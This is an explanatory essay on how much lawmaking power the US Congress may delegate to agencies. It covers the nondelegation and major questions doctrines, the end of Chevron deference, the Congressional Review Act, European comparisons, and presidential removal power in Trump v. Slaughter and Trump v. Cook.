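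## How much lawmaking power a legislature may hand to agencies

Voters choose many state judges, but they do not elect the officials who write federal regulations. Those officials get their authority through delegation, a statute's grant of rulemaking power. Some grants are so broad that Congress has decided little beyond who will write the rules. Opponents of broad grants invoke the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a legislature may not give away its lawmaking power.

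### The argument against broad delegation

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress.
2. Congress may not transfer that power to anyone else.
3. Making policy choices that bind private citizens is an exercise of legislative power.
4. A statute transfers that power if it lets an agency make such choices without real guidance.
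5. Courts should therefore refuse to apply such a statute.

Article I of the Constitution opens by giving Congress the legislative power, and no clause expressly forbids Congress to transfer it. Those who think such transfers are banned often cite John Locke, who argued in 1689 that the people authorize a legislature to make laws, not to make other legislators. On this view, the representatives whom citizens elect may not pass the job to people the citizens did not choose.

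Policy choices are hard to separate from technical details. For example, lowering the four-foot threshold in the rule that protects warehouse workers from falls would protect more workers but cost employers more. Almost every regulation involves such a choice, and no Congress could make them all. Whether a statute transfers legislative power therefore depends on how much guidance it gives the agency. Justice Scalia accepted in principle that Congress may not transfer this power, but wrote in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) that courts could not easily enforce the limit because the dispute is over how much delegation is too much.

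The conclusion also raises Bickel's difficulty, because a court that strikes down a delegation overturns a statute that elected representatives passed. Ely nonetheless wanted courts to enforce the doctrine. On his theory, a ruling that forces legislators to take a position can make Congress more accountable, because legislators who leave hard choices to an agency avoid answering for them at the next election.

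### The "intelligible principle"

A 1922 statute required the president to find out how much American and foreign production costs differed and to adjust tariffs to make up the difference. President Calvin Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four to six cents a pound. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the statute because the cost rule was an "intelligible principle" that Congress had laid down for the president to follow.

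Seven years later the Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central statute of Roosevelt's New Deal. One part let the president ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped beyond state quotas, but gave him no guidance on when to do so (*Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*). The other let him approve "codes of fair competition", which trade groups could draft for their own industries. The Court struck down this second part in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, throwing out the convictions of Brooklyn poultry dealers who had broken one of these codes by, among other things, letting customers pick out individual chickens. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Court has never struck down another statute on nondelegation grounds.

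The US Supreme Court has upheld laws that set very loose standards for agencies. In 1943, for example, it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) license broadcasters in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that could cover nearly any decision.

Four justices seemed ready to change this in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register but let the attorney general decide whether and how the requirement applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before the statute. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that this gave the attorney general unlimited discretion. Under Gorsuch's test, Congress must make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct. It may let an agency fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule, and it has more freedom to delegate where the president already has constitutional powers,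 as in foreign affairs.

The next major test concerned a charge on American phone bills. In 1996 Congress ordered telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, but it did not set an amount. Each quarter the FCC calculates what share of their revenue from interstate and international calls the companies must pay, by dividing the fund's expected costs by that expected revenue. The share rose from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025, and companies may pass the cost on to their customers. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

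In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The statute requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which she read as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. She gave the example of a friend who, asked to order sufficient food for five people, would not order 500 pizzas. The challengers wanted Congress to set a rate or a numerical cap. Kagan answered that under their test, a statute that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would be valid, while much tighter limits expressed in words would not.

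Gorsuch replied for the dissenters that the Court had never let an agency levy a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate or at least capped the total. He also disputed how tightly the statute's wording limits the FCC, because the agency treats several of the criteria as factors to weigh and can fund a service that fails some of them. The fund's spending had nearly doubled since 1998, after inflation, without any new statute. The rate rose much faster, partly because revenue from long-distance calls had shrunk. Kagan's pizza example shows that the FCC may not overcharge for a given programme, but the agency still has a large say in how many people its programmes serve.

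The decision left the test lenient, though a statute could still fail it. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the three main opinions all stressed proportionality, meaning that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, a defence of the doctrine published by the Cato Institute, argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a statute in future. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference had already reduced the danger of broad delegations. Both concern how courts read statutes, so judges can use them to narrow an agency's power without declaring the statute unconstitutional.

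### What early Congresses did

Gorsuch bases his stricter test on the Constitution's original meaning. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argued that the founders had no such rule. In 1790, for example, Congress required anyone trading with Native American tribes to get a licence and obey whatever regulations the president prescribed. It also let three officials grant patents for any invention they considered "sufficiently useful and important".

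Ilan Wurman replied the same year in *Nondelegation at the Founding*. He argued that most of the early examples concerned foreign affairs, the territories or government benefits, where Congress could leave more to the executive. He also relied on a 1791 debate in which a House member proposed letting the president choose mail routes. Other members objected that this was Congress's job, and the proposal failed. Mortenson and Bagley think members may simply have wanted to choose the routes themselves. The statute that eventually passed did let the postmaster general add some routes by contract.

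Nicholas Parrillo found an example that is harder for Wurman to explain. In 1798 Congress taxed houses and land across the country and let federal boards raise or lower the valuations of whole districts as they thought fair. The boards' power affected private property inside the states, where a strict nondelegation rule should have applied most clearly. The evidence suggests that early legislators took the objection to delegation seriously but had not agreed on a rule as strict as Gorsuch's. Even if they had, their agreement would not settle whether delegation is democratic today.

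### Delegation as a choice that legislators make

In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that even a broad grant of authority to an agency does not transfer legislative power. They wrote that Congress would transfer its power only if it let outsiders vote on bills or otherwise do the work of its members. A statute that authorizes regulations goes through both houses and the president like any other, so in their view Congress uses its power when it passes the statute, and an agency that issues rules under it is carrying out the law.

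In a 1985 article, Jerry Mashaw defended broad grants of power to agencies on democratic grounds. He argued that voters can punish a legislator for supporting a vague statute, as they can for a precise one. He also argued that broad grants let policy respond to a presidential election without Congress having to amend every statute. This second argument assumes that presidents control agencies and that voters hold presidents responsible for what agencies do.

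David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had sued to get lead out of petrol, argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that members of Congress claim credit for popular goals such as clean air and then blame the agency for the cost. If the statute itself had set the pollution limits, members would have had to vote for the benefits and the costs together.

Posner and Vermeule show that a delegated rule has a real link to an elected body. But that link can be very old, and Congress can grant power more easily than it can take it back. A majority of each house can grant a power with the president's signature. If a later president wants to keep the power and vetoes its repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. A delegation can therefore pass the authorization test and still do badly on reversibility.

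### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. A court applying the doctrine asks whether Congress granted the power clearly enough, rather than whether it could have granted it.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) base limits on power plants' emissions on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually based limits on equipment a plant could install or ways to run it more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits for coal plants on the assumption that their owners would produce less coal power and shift to gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that the phrase was too vague to support a plan that would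 change how the country made electricity. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad language because it cannot foresee every problem, and that the Court had blocked a delegation Congress had approved.

Supporters of the doctrine can argue that power is hard to take back once a court has wrongly allowed an agency to use it. Opponents may then need two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto, whereas Congress can correct a wrongful denial by granting the power in plain words. This is a good reason for caution about large claims of power, but passing a clear grant usually takes sixty votes in the Senate, so a wrongful denial can also last for decades. The Court also has not said how large a question must be to count as major. It has applied similar reasoning to a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers, and an eviction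 ban worth nearly $50 billion.

The doctrine's largest case so far concerned tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a national emergency. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country. The total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the statute does not authorize tariffs. They considered both the meaning of "regulate" and the rest of the statute (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

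The majority noted that no other federal statute uses "regulate" to grant a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it mentions duties and usually caps the rate, limits the time, or requires an investigation first. No earlier president had used the 1977 statute for tariffs. Kagan added that the statute's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 powers, such as blocking transfers and prohibiting exports, and that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue.

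Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the six as sharply split over the major questions doctrine. The nine justices took the following positions:

| Justices | Did the statute authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | It applies, and the president lacked clear authorization |
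| Gorsuch | No | It applies, as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role |
| Barrett | No | It applies, as part of reading words in context |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | It is unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs |
| Thomas | Yes | He agreed with Kavanaugh, and thought Congress could hand over the tariff power without limit |

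Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine to decide the tariff case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions that embrace it in different ways, including Kavanaugh's dissent. The dispute between Gorsuch and Barrett matters most for democracy. Barrett thinks a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, so she treats the doctrine as a way to work out what a statute means. Gorsuch would require Congress to use precise words to give up a major power. Barrett objected that when the Constitution lets Congress grant a power, judges should not read the statute more narrowly than its natural meaning.

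Gorsuch also accused Kagan and her two colleagues of inconsistency, because they had read equally broad language generously when it supported the vaccine mandate and debt relief. Kagan answered that she had used the same method each time and that this statute was different. The three dissenters had the opposite problem, because they had applied the doctrine against President Biden's programmes. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett used it against presidents of both parties. The pattern shows how much room the doctrine leaves for disagreement, though it does not prove that any justice voted for political reasons.

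### *Chevron* and *Loper Bright*

Most disputes about agency power are too small to count as major questions. From 1984 to 2024, courts decided many of them under *Chevron* deference, a rule more favorable to agencies. The rule is named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about air pollution from factories. Congress had required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution without saying whether a source was a whole plant or a single piece of equipment. Under Ronald Reagan, the EPA chose the whole plant, so a company could add a dirty boiler without a permit if it cut enough pollution elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court accepted this reading.

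The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the two steps courts followed afterwards. A court first asked whether the statute was clear on the point. If it was, the court applied it. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges thought another was better.

In *Chevron*, Justice John Paul Stevens gave a democratic argument for deferring to agencies. When Congress leaves a gap, someone has to make a policy choice to fill it. Agency officials are unelected, but they serve an elected president. Judges "have no constituency", he wrote, so they should respect the choices of those who do. The argument is strong if an ambiguity leaves a policy choice open, but weaker if Congress settled the question in clumsy words, because deference may then let a president depart from what elected legislators decided.

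The Court abandoned the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishers had challenged a regulation that made them pay up to about $710 a day for government observers on their boats. The statute let the agency require observers but did not say that herring boats had to pay for them. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies work, requires courts to decide questions of law themselves. A judge must now look for the best reading of a statute instead of only checking whether the agency's reading is reasonable.

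Courts may still give weight to an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), depending on how carefully reasoned, consistent, and persuasive it is. Past decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain binding precedent. Congress can also still expressly leave a choice to an agency, for instance by letting it define a term or set "reasonable" limits. The court then decides how far the grant extends and whether the agency stayed within it. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) gives *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* as an example. In that case, a federal appeals court let the department keep a minimum salary for exemption from overtime pay because Congress had told it to define who was exempt.

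### How agencies have fared since

Lower courts began citing *Loper Bright* immediately. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted more than 400 citations in the ruling's first six months. Courts had cited *Chevron* about 450 times a year.

Goodwin and Holm's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026) found that agencies won 57 percent of the disputes over statutory meaning that it examined, down from about 70 percent under *Chevron*, and that judges had no common framework for applying *Loper Bright*. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, reports these figures in *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, and its opponents accept them. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the lower win rate over the first fourteen months as a sign that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their authority.

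Earlier research would predict a fall of roughly this size. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found in 2017 that agencies won about 77 percent of disputes in the federal appeals courts when judges applied *Chevron*, but 56 percent when they applied *Skidmore*. Still, a win rate can change because different cases reach court. Companies may now bring weaker challenges they would once have thought hopeless, which would raise the agencies' win rate and hide part of the effect. Agencies may also have stopped issuing their boldest rules.

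One contrary finding comes from *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, apparently a student project, which compared 173 cases from before and after the decision and found that agencies won 8.5 percent more often afterwards. Forty-five of the cases came from a single immigration tribunal, whose success rate rose by 14.6 percent. A sample with so many immigration cases is weak evidence of how regulations on pollution or medicine will fare in court.

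The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) reported before *Loper Bright* that most major rules go unchallenged in court, and that recently appointed judges were already citing *Chevron* much less often. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* (Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen) describes challenges to the most controversial readings of statutes, such as those on whether a ban on discrimination in health care covers sexual orientation.

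### Whether power goes back to Congress

The direct effect of *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron*, was to move the choice between plausible readings of a statute from agencies to courts. Congress could already correct an agency's reading by passing a statute, and it must still pass one to correct a judge's. This weakens the claim, often made by *Chevron*'s opponents, that overruling it returned lawmaking to Congress.

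Internet regulation shows how this affects voters. The FCC regulated broadband as a public utility under Barack Obama, stopped under Trump, and started again under Biden. In January 2025 three judges on a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that the statute did not allow this. A future president elected on a promise to restore the policy cannot do so through the FCC unless the courts change their interpretation or Congress acts. The earlier changes did make the rule unstable for businesses. Gorsuch has complained that agencies change position as politics change, but Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports research by Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack on appeals court decisions from 2004 onwards. They found that agencies rarely reversed a reading that a court had upheld under *Chevron*.

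The tariff ruling did more to protect Congress's power. Roberts pointed out that under the president's reading of the 1977 statute, legislators who opposed the tariffs could end them only with a veto-proof majority. After the ruling, a president who wants such tariffs under that statute has to persuade Congress to pass a law. Kavanaugh suggested that other statutes would allow most of the tariffs anyway, but Congress attached conditions to those statutes.

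A ruling against an agency therefore gives Congress real power when it stops the president from acting alone against a majority of legislators. It gives Congress much less when the agency had been filling a gap that legislators are too divided to fill. In that case the judges' reading is likely to last, especially now that Congress rarely overrides courts.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel regulations itself. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send every new rule to both houses before it takes effect, as Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* explains. Congress then has a limited period to pass a resolution of disapproval, which senators cannot filibuster but the president can veto. If the resolution becomes law, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new statute authorizes it, and nobody can challenge the cancellation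 in court.

Congress seldom uses its power to cancel agency rules. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act* counts 91,730 final rules between March 1996 and June 2025, against 506 resolutions of disapproval introduced and 36 that became law, or about one for every 2,500 rules. Congress's silence on the other rules is not good evidence that it approved of them, just as silence is not good evidence of approval for court rulings. Many of the rules were routine, and a president will normally veto a resolution against his own administration's rule.

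For this reason, most successful resolutions come soon after a change of president, when a new Congress can still repeal rules from the last months of the old administration. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* records 42 repeals by 11 December 2025, 20 of them up to June 2021 and 22 in Trump's second term. Presidents had vetoed 17 resolutions. The 22 repeals made up almost a third of the 68 statutes that Congress enacted in 2025.

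Biden's student debt plan shows how a veto can defeat a majority in Congress. In 2023 both houses voted to cancel the plan, and Biden vetoed the resolution. Three weeks later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court held that he lacked the authority to carry it out. Whether or not the Court read the statute correctly, its ruling matched a recent vote by elected legislators, a form of support that most statutory rulings lack.

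Susan Dudley and Steve Balla, writing for the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center in April 2026, observe that Congress has begun to use the Act in unanticipated ways. In 2025, for example, it cancelled federal permission for California to set stricter vehicle emission standards, although Congress's auditors had concluded that the permission was not a rule under the Act. The proposed REINS Act would go further by requiring both houses to approve any major rule before it took effect. Approved rules would have much better democratic credentials, but the veto points that block statutes could also block rules that a majority wants.

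### Delegation rules in Europe

European constitutions state limits on delegation, while the U.S. Constitution leaves those limits to judges. Under Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law, a statute may authorize ministers to issue regulations only if it specifies the content, purpose and scope of the power. The drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court has added that parliament must decide essential matters itself, especially those that affect basic rights.

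German judges enforce these limits. In 2016 they struck down part of a beef-labelling statute because it made breaches of EU rules a crime but let a minister decide which breaches counted. Under the standard in *Consumers' Research*, the statute might have been upheld because its subject and purpose were clear.

The EU has a similar rule in Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An EU law may let the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. It can let the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, revoke the power or block a particular measure. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive action without sending a bill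 to the president. After *Chadha*, Congress amended a law that had let it end a national emergency without the president's signature.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the idea of essential elements in 2012, when it annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and take people to other countries, and the judges considered granting these powers a political choice for the legislature. The court kept the rules in force until the legislature replaced them, so patrols could continue.

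These cases show that courts can enforce limits on delegation without stopping the government from functioning. But a German cabinet normally has a majority in parliament and can get a defective statute amended. An American president often faces opposition in the House or a filibuster in the Senate, so a similar ruling there could leave a problem with no rule.

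## Expertise and presidential control as grounds for agency authority

Agencies have to make choices even within tight legislative limits. Their defenders argue that these choices should be accepted because agency officials work under an elected president and know more about their subject than legislators or judges do. These reasons conflict when a president wants something that the specialists advise against. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) strengthened presidential control by letting the president dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably those of dozens of similar agencies, for any reason.

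### The case for experts

James Landis had served on the FTC and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission before he wrote *The Administrative Process* (1938), the classic defence of expert agencies. He thought that three separate branches of government could not manage a modern economy. Legislators lack the time to learn how a stock exchange polices its brokers, and judges see only the disputes brought to court. An agency can study one industry all year. Landis wanted it to write rules, investigate breaches and decide cases, so that it could apply what it learned from each task to the others. He also welcomed protecting agency leaders from dismissal by the president.

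Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* traces this ideal to Woodrow Wilson, who was a political scientist before he was president. In 1887 Wilson compared public involvement in administration to a rustic handling delicate machinery. Wilson's contempt for voters does not refute Landis, because Landis's claim was about results, but good results give an agency only output legitimacy.

Gorsuch also doubts that neutral experts ever ran these agencies. His example is William Humphrey, a former congressman and failed Senate candidate who joined the FTC in 1925. Humphrey had close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated, and he seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty. One such appointment is weak evidence about the economists and lawyers on an agency's staff. However, Landis himself lost some of his confidence. In a 1960 report to President-elect John F. Kennedy,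 he complained of long delays, poor appointments and commissioners who had grown too close to the industries they regulated. He recommended more coordination from the White House.

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath relies less on technical knowledge in *The Machinery of Government* (2020). He points out that career civil servants make many decisions without real guidance from elected politicians. He thinks that in these cases they should apply principles built into the liberal state that supporters of different parties can share, chiefly efficiency, equality and individual liberty, rather than their private morals. This explains well why a tax inspector should treat both parties' donors alike. It is less helpful when the principles conflict, because an official then has to decide which matters more.

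### Choosing how much risk to accept

Technical knowledge alone cannot determine the American limit on fine particles (soot and other specks small enough to lodge deep in the lungs). Congress told the EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and in 2001 the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets such limits. But scientists have not found a level below which fine particles are clearly harmless, and nobody could reduce them to zero, so the EPA has to decide how much risk to allow.

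In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It estimated that in 2032 the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and cost about $590 million. If it prevents that many, each death avoided would cost about $130,000, which most people would probably think worth paying.

A further cut might be a harder choice. Suppose it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year at a cost of $15 billion, or $15 million for each death prevented. Epidemiologists can estimate the deaths and engineers can estimate the cost, but their expertise can't establish that the money is well spent, or how much it matters if one town loses its factory while people elsewhere breathe cleaner air.

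The EPA's scientific advisers have disagreed too. In 2019 most members of its advisory committee on air quality supported keeping the limit at 12. President Biden's EPA replaced the members, and the new committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. New studies explain some of the change since 2019. But advisers who reviewed the same evidence chose different numbers, partly because they differed over how cautious to be when the evidence is uncertain.

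Heath defends cost-benefit analysis as a way for officials to avoid imposing their own values. They can look at the trade-offs people already make, such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. The EPA uses such evidence to value each death avoided at roughly $10 million. By that measure, the hypothetical cut would cost too much.

The method still leaves officials with moral choices. In 2003 the EPA stopped using an alternative calculation that valued the deaths of people over 70 at 37 percent less than other deaths. It had based the discount on surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Older Americans protested, demanding to be counted equally, and no such survey could show that they were wrong. The EPA's expertise is a strong reason to believe its estimate of how many people a limit will save, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how many deaths the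 public should accept.

### Control by an elected president

If choosing an acceptable risk is a political decision, an elected politician may have a better claim to make it. Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later became a Supreme Court justice, defended this view in *Presidential Administration* (2001). Clinton had directed agencies to write particular rules, including limits on marketing tobacco to children, and then presented the results as his own. Kagan thought this made agencies more accountable. Voters know who the president is, but few can name the head of the Food and Drug Administration.

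Presidents also control rules by having the White House review drafts. Under a 1981 order from Ronald Reagan and a later one from Bill Clinton, agencies send important draft rules, with estimates of their costs and benefits, to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. The office consults other departments and can ask for changes or return the draft. In 2011 Barack Obama publicly asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, an air pollutant, which the head of the agency had wanted. Because his request was public, voters could hold him responsible for it when he ran for re-election the following year.

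Most White House review is harder to see. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, found in 2010 that agencies rarely disclosed how this review had changed a rule. Kagan's argument works well for decisions that a president announces, but poorly for changes that his staff request in private.

Kagan accepted that Congress could shield some agencies from the president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory disagree. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president. He cannot carry out every law alone, and they argue that the officials who help him are using his power, so he must be able to control them. Most supporters think this includes dismissing them at will. On that view, a statute that limits his reasons for dismissing them is invalid, even if a previous president signed it.

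The theory is mainly a claim about what the Constitution means, but it also has a democratic rationale. James Madison told the First Congress in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and from him to the community. Böckenförde's chain of legitimation has the same structure.

### Whether an election approves a rule

Winning an election does not by itself give presidents a mandate for their policies, though they often claim it does. A simple example shows why. Candidates A and B disagree about three proposed rules. Five equal-sized groups of voters each vote for the candidate they agree with on more of the rules.

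| Group | Agrees on rule 1 with | Agrees on rule 2 with | Agrees on rule 3 with | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |

Candidate A wins with 60 percent of the vote, even though 60 percent of voters oppose A's position on each of the three rules. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real voters also care more about some issues than others, which makes a mandate even harder to infer. Robert Dahl made a similar point in 1990, when he called the presidential mandate a myth. In 2024 Donald Trump won 49.8 percent of the votes cast, which means just under a third of eligible voters voted for him.

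A president has a better case when he campaigned on a specific promise that voters knew about. Few of the thousands of rules agencies issue each year carry out such a promise. An election gives the president authority to choose within the law and makes him answerable for the choice, but it does not show that the public approved of a particular rule. Voters also have less control over a president in his second term because the Constitution bars him from being elected again, though they can still punish his party.

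### *Humphrey's Executor*

For more than a century, Congress limited the president's control over some decisions. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, and later used a similar design for other agencies. At the FTC, created in 1914, five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

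Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey in 1933 because he wanted a commissioner friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had sided with the president in *Myers*, the postmaster case, but nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it held unanimously that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and that it used no executive power.

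That description was hard to defend, because the FTC investigated companies and brought cases against them. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that people would now call the FTC's powers at least partly executive. Congress nevertheless relied on the 1935 ruling. Within weeks of it, the House added similar protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions.

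### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat nominated by Trump, joined the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her for a second term in 2024. In March 2025 Trump dismissed her and the other Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A district court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to order Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and took up the case itself.

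On 29 June 2026 six justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC, under some eighty statutes, issues binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues on behalf of the United States. He considered all of these to be exercises of executive power and concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners at will. Roberts relied on the wording of Article II, *Myers*, and the First Congress, which in his view recognized in 1789 that the president already had the power to remove executive officers.

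Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that when one person is in charge, voters know whom to thank or blame, and whom to vote out. He denied that protecting commissioners takes an agency out of politics, because it may only make them more dependent on Congress. He supported this by quoting Kagan's 2001 article, although she joined the dissent. Her position was consistent, since she had argued for presidential control only where Congress had not chosen independence.

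Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, noted that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power to remove officials. She also noted that Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". She thought the debate of 1789 had left open whether Congress could limit the power. Roberts answered that Hamilton may have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the executive power. The dispute suggests that the founders' views were less settled than the majority claimed.

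Sotomayor accepted that accountability to the president matters, but she also valued stability and impartiality. A commissioner who can lose her job for displeasing the president may hesitate to investigate his friends. Presidents already had other ways to control the FTC, since they chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. The agency's priorities had also changed from one administration to the next. The German constitutional court weighed similar safeguards when it accepted independent bank supervision in 2019. Roberts, by contrast, treated the power to dismiss commissioners as indispensable.

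The ruling also raises Bickel's difficulty, because Congress cannot restore the commissioners' protection by statute. More than a dozen presidents had governed with independent agencies, and several had signed laws creating them. The majority could reply, as Ely did for the reapportionment cases, that it was giving voters more control. That defense is weaker here, because voters who wanted the president to control the FTC could have elected a Congress that repealed the commissioners' protection, while Alabama's voters could not easily have used elections to fix districts that made their votes unequal.

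Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its effect on earlier delegations. Congress had given independent agencies broad power to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because the president could not fully control them. He noted that Landis himself had linked independence to broad grants of power. The president now controls powers that Congress might never have given him directly, and he can veto a bill to take them back. On the tests used to compare sources of law, a future FTC rule would be more accountable but less clearly authorized. Gorsuch wants the Court to respond by enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly, which would shift more decisions to judges.

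### The exception for the Federal Reserve

Roberts left the Federal Reserve out of the FTC ruling. The Court dealt with the Fed the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. In August 2025 Trump had announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook sued, relying on the governors' "for cause" protection, and lower courts kept her in office during the case.

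The Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority held that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them (perhaps only in writing), and that the governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional. The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify dismissal, so Trump might still be able to remove her.

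Roberts based the third point on history. The First Congress created the Bank of the United States in 1791 and put it under directors the president did not control, and a second bank followed in 1816. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026) quotes him as saying that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country last gave up an independent central bank.

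This is close to Landis's case for insulating experts. A president facing an election may want low interest rates now even if they cause inflation later, so the public can benefit if the president does not control rates. But a president may also want cheap electricity now even if it makes nuclear power less safe later, and nuclear regulators probably lost their protection. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. The Federal Reserve also does ordinary regulatory work, including seeking penalties of up to $1 million a day. Kagan had already objected in 2025, when an unsigned order from the Court first signalled the exception. According to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), she wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same constitutional basis as that of other agencies.

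Some justices in the *Slaughter* majority were uneasy too. Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Thomas thought the governors' protection was invalid if the Court had to decide the question. The exception may well be good for the economy, but the majority did not explain why old institutions should have independence that Congress cannot give new ones.

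### Executive Order 14215

Trump began extending his control over independent agencies before the Court ruled. In February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, which required them to submit important draft rules for White House review. Earlier presidents had largely exempted them from that review. The order covered the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks but not its monetary policy.

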